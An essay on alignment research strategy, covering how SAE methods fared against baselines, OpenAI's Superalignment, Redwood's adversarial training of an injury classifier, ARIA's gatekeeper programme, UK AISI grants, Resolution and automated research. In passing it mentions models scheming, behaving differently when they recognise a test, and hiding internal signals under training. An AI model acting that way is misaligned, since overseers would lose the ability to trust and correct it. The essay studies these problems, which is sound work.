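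The same researchers noted in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAEs had been the most popular topic in the field for a year and a half, and that relatively few papers had rigorously compared them with standard baselines. They still thought it reasonable to work on better SAEs, as long as people didn't confuse doing so with believing in the current ones.

### Random networks and random features

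Another kind of baseline removes what a method is supposed to find. If SAEs explain what a language model has learned, they should do much worse on a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ordinary language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. An AI model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge where the feature was active in other text.

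In many of the comparisons, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The scores overlapped most in the larger models, while in small ones the trained networks still scored visibly higher. When the researchers fed the models random noise instead of words, scores fell almost to chance, so the measure could detect complete nonsense.

A likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about which word it received. A feature that is active only for the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, even in a network that has learned nothing about Tuesdays. Heap and colleagues found that in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. So the SAEs did pick up something the trained networks had learned, but the standard score didn't reflect it.

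*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features are wrong.

They then fixed parts of SAEs for real models at random values, so those parts could not learn. These random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The random and trained versions scored 0.69 and 0.72 on a probing test, and 0.73 and 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. The artificial data may not closely resemble a real model, so the 7% to 9% figure does not estimate how many features Anthropic or OpenAI found. The comparison on real models doesn't have that problem,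 and it makes most published scores from before 2025 weak evidence that SAEs find a model's own concepts.

### Benchmarks that arrived after the money

All three common benchmarks came after the companies had trained their big collections of SAEs in 2024. AxBench appeared in January 2025, SAEBench in March and MIB in April.

In *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. Most designers had tried to improve reconstruction for a given number of active features, but this did not reliably improve results on practical measures. One newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, was slightly worse by that measure but much better at keeping concepts separate. Simple baselines also beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

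Training an SAE to use few features can make those features unreliable. Every pig is a mammal, so a complete description of a text about pigs would need two active features, "pig" and "mammal". An SAE can activate only one if it instead learns "pig" and "mammal except pig". The feature that appears to represent mammals then fails to activate on pigs, and a person who relied on it would have no warning. Karvonen and colleagues included a measure of this fault, which is called feature absorption.

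The new standard also had problems. A year later, David Chanin, who had helped write it, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). He found that two of them could fall as an SAE was trained longer, and others varied too much to distinguish similar designs. Only seven of 34 variants of the measures could do so reliably, and four of those were the old reconstruction measures. The most reliable of the newer ones was a probing test based on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, which covers 113 datasets instead of five. For about a year, then, people choosing between SAE designs may often have relied on differences that were just noise.

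*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) covers interpretability methods more generally. It tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate step. To add 17 and 25, for example, a model might carry a 1. A researcher picks the features that supposedly store the carried digit and replaces their values with those from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they are the right features, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

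For the carried digit in one Gemma 2 model, this worked 33% of the time with plain neurons and 32% with SAE features, averaged over layers. On easy science questions, where the hidden step was the letter of the answer, neurons reached 82% and SAE features 70%. A method that learns its directions from labelled examples did best overall. Mueller and colleagues considered these results encouraging because they separated better methods from worse ones.

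Other people quickly started using the benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), teams in a competition based on MIB found better ways to locate both circuits and intermediate steps. Some of the largest gains came from methods not restricted to straight directions in activation space.

Investing before testing was partly unavoidable, because nobody could test SAEs on a real language model until somebody had trained good ones. Wu and colleagues, Mueller and colleagues, and Chanin all used Google DeepMind's free SAEs, so the investment also paid for much of the evidence against the method. But linear probes predate the SAE boom, and anyone with an SAE and a few labelled datasets could have compared the two in 2023.

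### How researchers responded

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course the most. In an April 2024 update, the team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later said he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) blamed the habit of improving mediocre measures without finding out what SAEs were good for.

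Nanda said the team's trials on concrete tasks showed that SAEs were good at suggesting explanations when nobody knew what was going on inside a model, but did worse than simple methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The controlled tests support his claim about known concepts. The claim that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations depends more on researchers' experience, because it is hard to score a method on discoveries that nobody expected.

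In December 2025 the team announced a new programme in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its researchers now start from a problem that matters for making advanced AI go well, such as a model that behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested. They then choose a smaller, measurable task on today's models. They may still explore out of curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for an objective task to check whether they have found anything true and useful. The team called on other researchers in industry and universities to work the same way.

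Nanda's favourite example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. He said that simply subtracting activations had worked and that ambitious methods had been useless. This is a little unfair, since one of the most influential directions came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

Nanda did not give up on the field. In July 2025 he told interviewer Rob Wiblin that he had gone from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to expecting a "high chance of medium big deal". A funder could reasonably prefer either bet, depending on what else they fund.

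Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, defended the original aim of fully understanding neural networks. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he presented as a personal opinion, he argued that a model's behaviour alone may not show which explanation for it is correct, for instance if the model is secretly scheming. He also argued that future systems will probably differ from today's, and that researchers who don't know why a method works can't predict when it will stop working.

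Gao also argued that ambitious work does get feedback. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised, which leaves plenty of room to improve. As evidence of progress, he compared the sizes of circuits, the sets of components that produce a behaviour. A famous circuit from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, to explain how a model completes one type of sentence. OpenAI's newer method explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the newer circuits come from small models that OpenAI trained to be easy to understand, and Gao could only guess that the method would extend to existing models.

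Commenters disagreed about whether the aim makes sense. One thought full understanding was impossible because a model contains far more detail than a person can take in. This commenter added that if "ambitious" researchers settle for good partial explanations, it is unclear how they differ from pragmatic ones. Another replied that pragmatic methods are limited, because training against a signal from inside a model may teach the model to hide that signal, whereas understanding what causes a problem could let developers fix it directly. A third was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were trying different approaches, as long as both kept publishing.

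A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained of a "marginalist mindset" in AI safety, in which large parts of the field no longer even try to solve the whole problem. The commenter was mainly criticising other work, but the complaint is similar to Wentworth's worry about the streetlight effect.

Anthropic combined SAE features with other tools in its 2026 audits, taking neither side completely. Other researchers also continue to work on SAEs, with stronger baselines. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAE features with probes on the full activations and with 20 randomly chosen features. Such comparisons were rare two years earlier.

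### Lock-in or a field correcting itself

Lee Sharkey, who had helped start the work on SAEs in 2022, saw the tests as part of a longer pattern. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), he argued that mechanistic interpretability already has a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism (the study of thinking through networks of simple units). He described two "waves" within that paradigm. The first lasted from about 2012 to 2021 and ended in a crisis. The second began around 2022, and he thought it had entered its own crisis by 2025. He hoped for a third wave based on parameter decomposition, which breaks a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts.

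Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, agreed with much of this but had doubts about the third wave. Shai thought parameter decomposition sounded a lot like the second wave with weights in place of activations. Shai also thought the inherited framework itself might be wrong. Neuroscientists can blame slow progress on the difficulty of experimenting on brains, but the framework has not taken interpretability researchers very far either, even though experiments on language models are easy. Shai asked whether having a poor paradigm is any different in practice from having none. Sharkey accepted that whether interpretability has a paradigm is partly subjective.

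Shai's second doubt limits what we can learn from the tests. Linear probes and SAE features are both directions in activation space, so even when probes beat SAEs, both methods rely on the assumption that models store concepts as directions. The gains from less restricted methods in the MIB competition hint that this assumption may be making researchers' methods less effective.

The evidence on the narrower question, whether the field was locked in to SAEs, is mixed:

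| | Suggests lock-in | Suggests self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Strong baselines arrived more than a year after the first SAE results on language models | Google DeepMind's team cut back within about two months of AxBench |
| Who tested the method | Many of the tests came from universities, after the companies had spent heavily | The team behind Gemma Scope published one of the most damaging results itself |
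| What carried over | Free SAEs and courses still lead newcomers to the method | Google DeepMind found that its researchers' skills, tools and tastes transferred well |
| Later research | Work on SAEs continued after the negative results | Newer papers use stronger baselines |

The delay is the best evidence for lock-in, because there was no technical reason for it. SAEs also show one sign of an agenda that is popular for the wrong reason, since they did well on measures their developers chose but poorly against simple methods on many other tasks. Another sign, that newcomers keep arriving after a failed test, is harder to judge. Arb Research's list for 2025 still includes plenty of work on sparse coding, but many of those projects must have started before the bad results came out.

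On the other hand, Google DeepMind's researchers moved away from SAEs quickly. They announced that they were cutting back eleven months after the update that named SAEs as their main work. They had put more into the method than almost anyone, and they kept their jobs, their computing and most of their software. Google DeepMind's judgement that their skills transferred well is not independent, but the team's later output makes it plausible. On balance, this looks more like a correction that came a year late than like the lock-in of light-water reactors.

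The correction may have been quick because testing the methods and changing direction were both easy. Training a probe takes little time, whereas a large Alzheimer's trial takes years. An alignment agenda without a quick test could stay popular for much longer. Google DeepMind's researchers moved to other work on the same models, with many of the same colleagues. Leaving interpretability for agent foundations would have meant giving up much more.

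No similar field stayed dispersed, so nobody can say whether dispersion would have led to earlier tests. Rival groups would have had more reason to check whether SAEs beat a linear probe. But without large teams and free tools, they might not have had SAEs good enough to make a negative result convincing.

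## Large projects in alignment itself

Alignment research has had a few large projects, though even the biggest are far smaller than the Human Genome Project. When one disappoints, the idea may have been wrong, which is a reason to drop the agenda. But the organisation may never have tested the idea properly, which only shows that someone should run the work differently.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

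In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led it together. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team would build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use huge amounts of computing to run it at scale. To trust the automated researcher, the team needed three things:

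1. A training method that works on tasks people can't easily judge, using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems.
2. Ways to check the result, including automated searches for bad behaviour and for worrying patterns inside the model.
3. A test of the whole process, in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. It never said exactly what that meant. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said nobody had explained whether the team would get 20% in each year, 5% a year, or very little until the end. The promised amount was also fixed, so it would shrink as a share of OpenAI's computing as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing doubled every year, 5% of the July 2023 amount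 would be 2.5% of the total a year later.

The team seems to have received far less than it was promised. Half a dozen people told Kahn that it never got close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. A summary of a later *New Yorker* investigation, daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, puts the figure at 1% to 2%. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then stopped working with the team. That left the team without anyone influential enough to argue for its share, although one source said the problem had existed from the start.

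Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

In December 2023 the team published experiments on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, the problem that Wen and colleagues later gave to their AI agents. Sutskever and Leike also co-wrote the paper on GPT-4's sparse autoencoders. But one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

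This was mainly a failure of the organisation, since the team never had the resources to test its plan. There was also some disagreement about the plan itself. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted to emphasise testing models under development more than theoretical approaches to future ones.

Superalignment had several lines of research, from scalable oversight to interpretability, but they all lost their team in the same week because they depended on the same executives. Agendas with different scientific assumptions can still fail together if one person controls their budgets. Kidd's "decorrelated failure modes" should therefore include failures of management and funding.

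### Redwood Research's first big project

Redwood Research's first main project was a much smaller effort focused on one idea, adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model fail and developers then train the model on those failures. In October 2021 Redwood had ten staff and wanted to do valuable alignment work that would not otherwise happen. Open Philanthropy gave it about $20 million in 2021 and 2022 for all its activities.

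The researchers chose a simple task in which a language model continued pieces of fiction and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Injuries in the stories stood in for real-world catastrophes. Contractors tried to write injuries that the classifier would miss, using a tool that suggested which words to replace. The researchers wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. They thought this would be the first demonstration that a deep learning system could avoid a hard-to-define disaster with extremely high reliability.

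Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) reported that the training made the classifier harder to fool, with contractors using the tool needing 26 minutes to find a failure instead of 13. But in a retrospective later that year, the team said it had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. The training had not reduced the rate of failures on randomly chosen text. One of the researchers took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.1%.

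The retrospective gave several reasons:

- Most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, so the classifier had little practice with the worst ones.
- The team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with its final tools, which let contractors repeat the same tricks.
- The models were too small to learn much from the roughly 6,000 examples.
- The classifier could fail just because it hadn't understood a story. A bigger model would have done better at this without teaching anybody much about alignment.

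The researchers concluded that the poor result did not show adversarial training to be a dead end, because their own choices could explain it. The failure was therefore mostly in how they designed and ran the experiment. One critic called the outcome unsurprising, since hundreds or even thousands of machine learning researchers had spent almost a decade failing to build robust defences. Someone replied that any ambitious programme would look bad early on if judged this way.

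Redwood moved to interpretability, laid off staff in several rounds, and by 2023 had a new agenda called AI control, which tries to prevent a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Its grant of more than $70 million in 2026 suggests that the early failure did no lasting damage. Concentrating a ten-person group on one project was a reasonable risk, partly because the group reported the failure candidly and soon changed direction. The same design mistakes would have done far more damage if most of the field had joined the project.

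### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, chose a more specific technical approach. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years to develop a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let other AI systems act only within agreed limits. In outline, it would work like this:

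1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the setting in which a system will act, such as an electricity grid, and specify what would count as harm.
2. A powerful AI, kept in isolation, proposes a way of running the grid, along with a proof that the chance of harm stays below a set limit.
3. A simple program that people have good reason to trust checks the proof.
4. If the system can't verify that an action is safe, a more cautious backup takes over.

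The approach is attractive because people can check a proof without trusting the AI that found it, and checking can be easy even when finding the proof was very hard. But the proof applies to the mathematical model of the grid, so it is worth little if the model leaves out something important.

ARIA divided the programme into tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) explains the plan to have a single nonprofit run the entire machine learning agenda. Up to five teams would share £1 million to write full proposals, and the chosen nonprofit would then receive £18 million. The rest of the programme depended on this organisation, which was supposed to approve the toolmakers' requirements in May 2026 and take over their code in 2027. But ARIA asked applicants to suggest many research directions and expect to drop most of them, so it wanted some variety within the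 organisation.

ARIA never made the £18 million award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, said that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected. A specialised team seemed much less valuable to him because many of the abilities it was meant to develop would probably soon appear anyway, so he thought ARIA would probably not choose any of the applicants. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately, Dalrymple agreed.

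The programme's aims have since changed as well. Nora Ammann now directs it, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. In the new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says that ARIA has moved the £18 million to tools. International agreement on gatekeepers now seems less likely in time, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while another team tries to break it. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

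ARIA handled this well. It had split the award into phases, reserved the right to fund nobody, and changed course before spending the £18 million. Japan's Fifth Generation project kept to its plan for ten years in a similar situation. The idea of AI-written proofs has survived, and better AI makes it more practical. The hope that governments would require gatekeepers for powerful AI has held up less well, for political as much as technical reasons.

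The change was still a loss for alignment, because verified software would make it harder for a misaligned AI to break into important systems but wouldn't make the AI pursue the right goals. ARIA's experience also shows how quickly a large commitment can go out of date when the AI industry is working on the same capabilities. The tools were a safer investment because people can use them with whichever AI models turn out to be best.

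### Sixty projects instead of one

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project took the opposite approach. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and totalled £27 million. The average was about £450,000, or one fortieth of what ARIA had planned to give its single machine learning organisation.

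UK AISI deliberately concentrated on areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated, and arranged its questions by academic discipline to attract people from outside the field. Three of the projects show the range:

- LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is designing an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, with as little tendency to pursue goals of its own as possible.
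- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

These projects have little in common, largely by design. OpenAI said it contributed partly because today's dominant methods might not scale as expected, in which case "uncorrelated" outside work would be especially important. Dung and Mai give similar advice.

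A £450,000 grant would not pay for a new interpretability laboratory, but many recipients already have university posts, and the fund can provide cloud computing and advice from UK AISI's researchers. The recipients therefore work on many agendas for many employers but can share some resources, as in the version of the budget model where common tools made small agendas viable. It is too early to compare the fund's results with those of a large organisation.

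Spreading money over 60 projects didn't make the funding secure, because scientifically independent projects could still all run out of money at once. UK AISI had said another round would open in summer 2026, but according to a later notice in *The Alignment Project*, it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Resolution's case for a large organisation

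Some of the people behind the Alignment Project have started a large organisation called Resolution, originally named Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, who was UK AISI's chief scientist, and two members of AISI's alignment team founded it in June 2026 with four people from the research nonprofit Timaeus. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, at least 50% more than the Superalignment team had when it closed.

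Coefficient Giving, Resolution's only funder so far, approved a $160 million grant in July, six weeks after the two first spoke. The Alignment Project's whole first round was worth less than a quarter as much, about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. According to Resolution, $108 million of the grant is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. These conditions mainly show whether Resolution can use more money. They don't test whether the research is working, which was the reason for spending in stages in the budget model.

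Resolution wants reasons to believe that a superintelligent system will be safe before anyone trains it. For example, its researchers hope to prove that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare if training continues long enough and certain assumptions hold. They don't expect to prove this for real neural networks, but they want to bring actual training as close as possible to the theorem's conditions. Resolution says it knows of no approach that is likely to succeed alone, so it plans to pursue many in parallel. It has four main reasons for doing this in one large organisation.

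**Frequent exchange.** Resolution expects partial successes in one area to fill gaps in another. Timaeus studies how neural networks learn, which might show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight could help with that. Learning theory might also help scalable oversight. Even if honest debate between models is stable in theory, debate is useless if ordinary training never reaches that point. Learning theory might show whether it can. Groups that share ideas every six months would have six exchanges in three years, compared with about 150 for people who meet weekly.

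This is a good argument for putting certain agendas close together, but it doesn't show that they need the same employer, since neighbouring groups can also meet every week. The main evidence is the founders' experience of working together across two organisations, which suggests that some of the benefit was available without a merger. Frequent contact also has a risk, because in Zollman's simulations well-connected researchers were quicker to abandon a good method after a run of bad luck.

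AI companies may keep their best models private for long periods and give access only to outsiders with strong security. One organisation can pay for that security once and use it for every agenda. This seems to be the strongest argument for large projects, because an AI company might refuse to deal with 20 small groups even if each could afford the security.

Resolution aims to have AI systems do much of its research, which requires skilled engineers and a lot of computing power. Small nonprofits would struggle to pay for both. A shared facility could supply some of this, as NDIF does for interpretability, but the software would be harder to share if it ran on private models.

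Resolution expects a single large organisation to raise money more easily than a group of small ones. It hopes to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100 million to $150 million if the early work goes well. The expectation may be right, but it depends on how funders behave. If they find it inconvenient to assess 20 small groups, they could pay somebody to do it.

Resolution has a federated structure to keep the advantages of small teams. A handful of research directors all report to Irving but have a lot of freedom to choose their area's direction, culture and staff. The areas depend on which directors join, and could include scalable oversight, learning theory, game theory and agent foundations. This structure resembles Kitcher's laboratories, whose directors can move a whole group into a neglected method, and the Manhattan Project's parallel teams. The directors' freedom hasn't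 yet been seriously tested, for example by two directors competing for the same computing budget.

Resolution also argues that safety work at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. It decided not to join a company because researchers there find it hard to resist urgent work on current models, and because it wants to be free to raise the alarm if it finds only obstacles. Resolution doesn't count the companies' projects to support its claim about too few bets, and it has an interest in the claim being true. But the claim fits Dung and Mai's conclusion that the companies' conventional methods tend to fail in the same scenarios. Resolution expects some pull towards uniformity in its own organisation too, and its areas already share the assumptions that theory can guide the training of real models and that AI can speed up the research.

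This arrangement may disadvantage people elsewhere in the field. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers who could found new teams are scarce, and that it may hire them. If Kidd is right that research leads are the main shortage, each one who joins Resolution could mean one fewer independent group. Resolution also doesn't plan to train researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, and admits that this could reduce their opportunities. It hopes to compensate by publishing quickly, recommending smaller groups to funders and passing on a small part of its grant. Sharing its automation software would probably help smaller groups more, but Resolution isn't sure that its security rules will allow this.

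Resolution is therefore a case for a large organisation with many agendas. Its arguments would not support closing most of the field's seventy agendas, and several of the arguments, such as the one for paying for security once, are stronger when more agendas share the cost.

### When AI does much of the research

Superalignment and Resolution both planned to rely on automated researchers, which improved a great deal between the two projects. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. It gave models and 24 human experts eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model or the expert designed each experiment, and the same AI programmer carried it out, so coding skill made no difference. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours.

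On average, the best expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing, the model would need about 17. The 95% interval for this factor is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. Computing efficiency by this measure has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has improved more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

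A group of three could use such a model to run experiments that once needed a much larger staff. Cheap labour might therefore bring many small agendas up to a useful size. But automation may also add costs, such as security, private models and engineers to manage hundreds of agents. The budget model from earlier can show why this matters. The funder again has 12 units of effort, and the table gives the chance that at least one agenda succeeds.

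| Fixed cost of starting research | 1 agenda | 2 agendas | 4 agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units per agenda, as before | 24% | 27% | 17% |
| 0.5 units per agenda, because AI builds the tools | 26% | 33% | 35% |
| 4 units per agenda, because automation needs expensive infrastructure | 22% | 16% | 0% |
| 4 units in total, which all the agendas share | 22% | 27% | 30% |

If AI makes it cheaper to start an agenda, four small ones do best. If AI makes it more expensive and nobody shares the cost, the funder does best by backing only one. Sharing the expensive infrastructure makes four agendas the best choice again, and Resolution plans to do this on a larger scale. So automation could reduce the number of organisations without reducing the number of agendas.

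Computing power is also less decisive than it may seem. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run lets a researcher learn from more rounds of results, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. A rich laboratory therefore has less of an advantage when each step of the research depends on the one before, and more when researchers can try thousands of variations at once. Agendas that suit this kind of search may attract more of the money, whether or not they are the most important.

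Automated researchers are also less reliable at choosing what to study. *rTaste* (2026) notes that *TasteVal* gives the model a problem instead of having it choose one. Chen and colleagues warn that their results with automated researchers may not extend to open-ended work that is hard to supervise. Anthropic published a test called TASTE, in which test-takers choose the better of two proposals for safety research. Models did worse than human researchers, although one commenter objected that the people could discuss and revise their judgements. The people agreed with the test's answers only about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If experts disagree this often about single proposals, they may disagree more about whole agendas.

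In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) focus on the risk of unnoticed mistakes by AIs that do alignment research without trying to sabotage it. Alignment researchers can't safely put a dangerous system in charge of something important to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. People must then judge how relevant each result is and how the results fit together, which they often do badly. An AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss, because reviewers correct the others. The paper lists dividing resources between research directions among the tasks that are hard to supervise, and a funder has to make that decision before concentrating on a few.

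Their argument also suggests that having many agendas could come to offer less protection, because copies of one model may make the same mistakes in every agenda they work on. Suppose two agendas each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a system is safe. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong 5.5% of the time, even if the agendas have nothing in common except the model.

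Irving and Jacob Pfau, who wrote that paper with Aleksandr Bowkis and Marie Buhl, later helped found Resolution. They accept that automation may not be reliable in time. Resolution hopes to catch more errors by testing results with both theory and experiments, and by having models from different companies check each other's work. It also expects researchers who notice a problem with automation in one area to warn those working in other areas. The checks will be most useful where a computer can verify a proof, and less useful for deciding whether the theorem has important implications for a real AI system, which still depends on human judgement.
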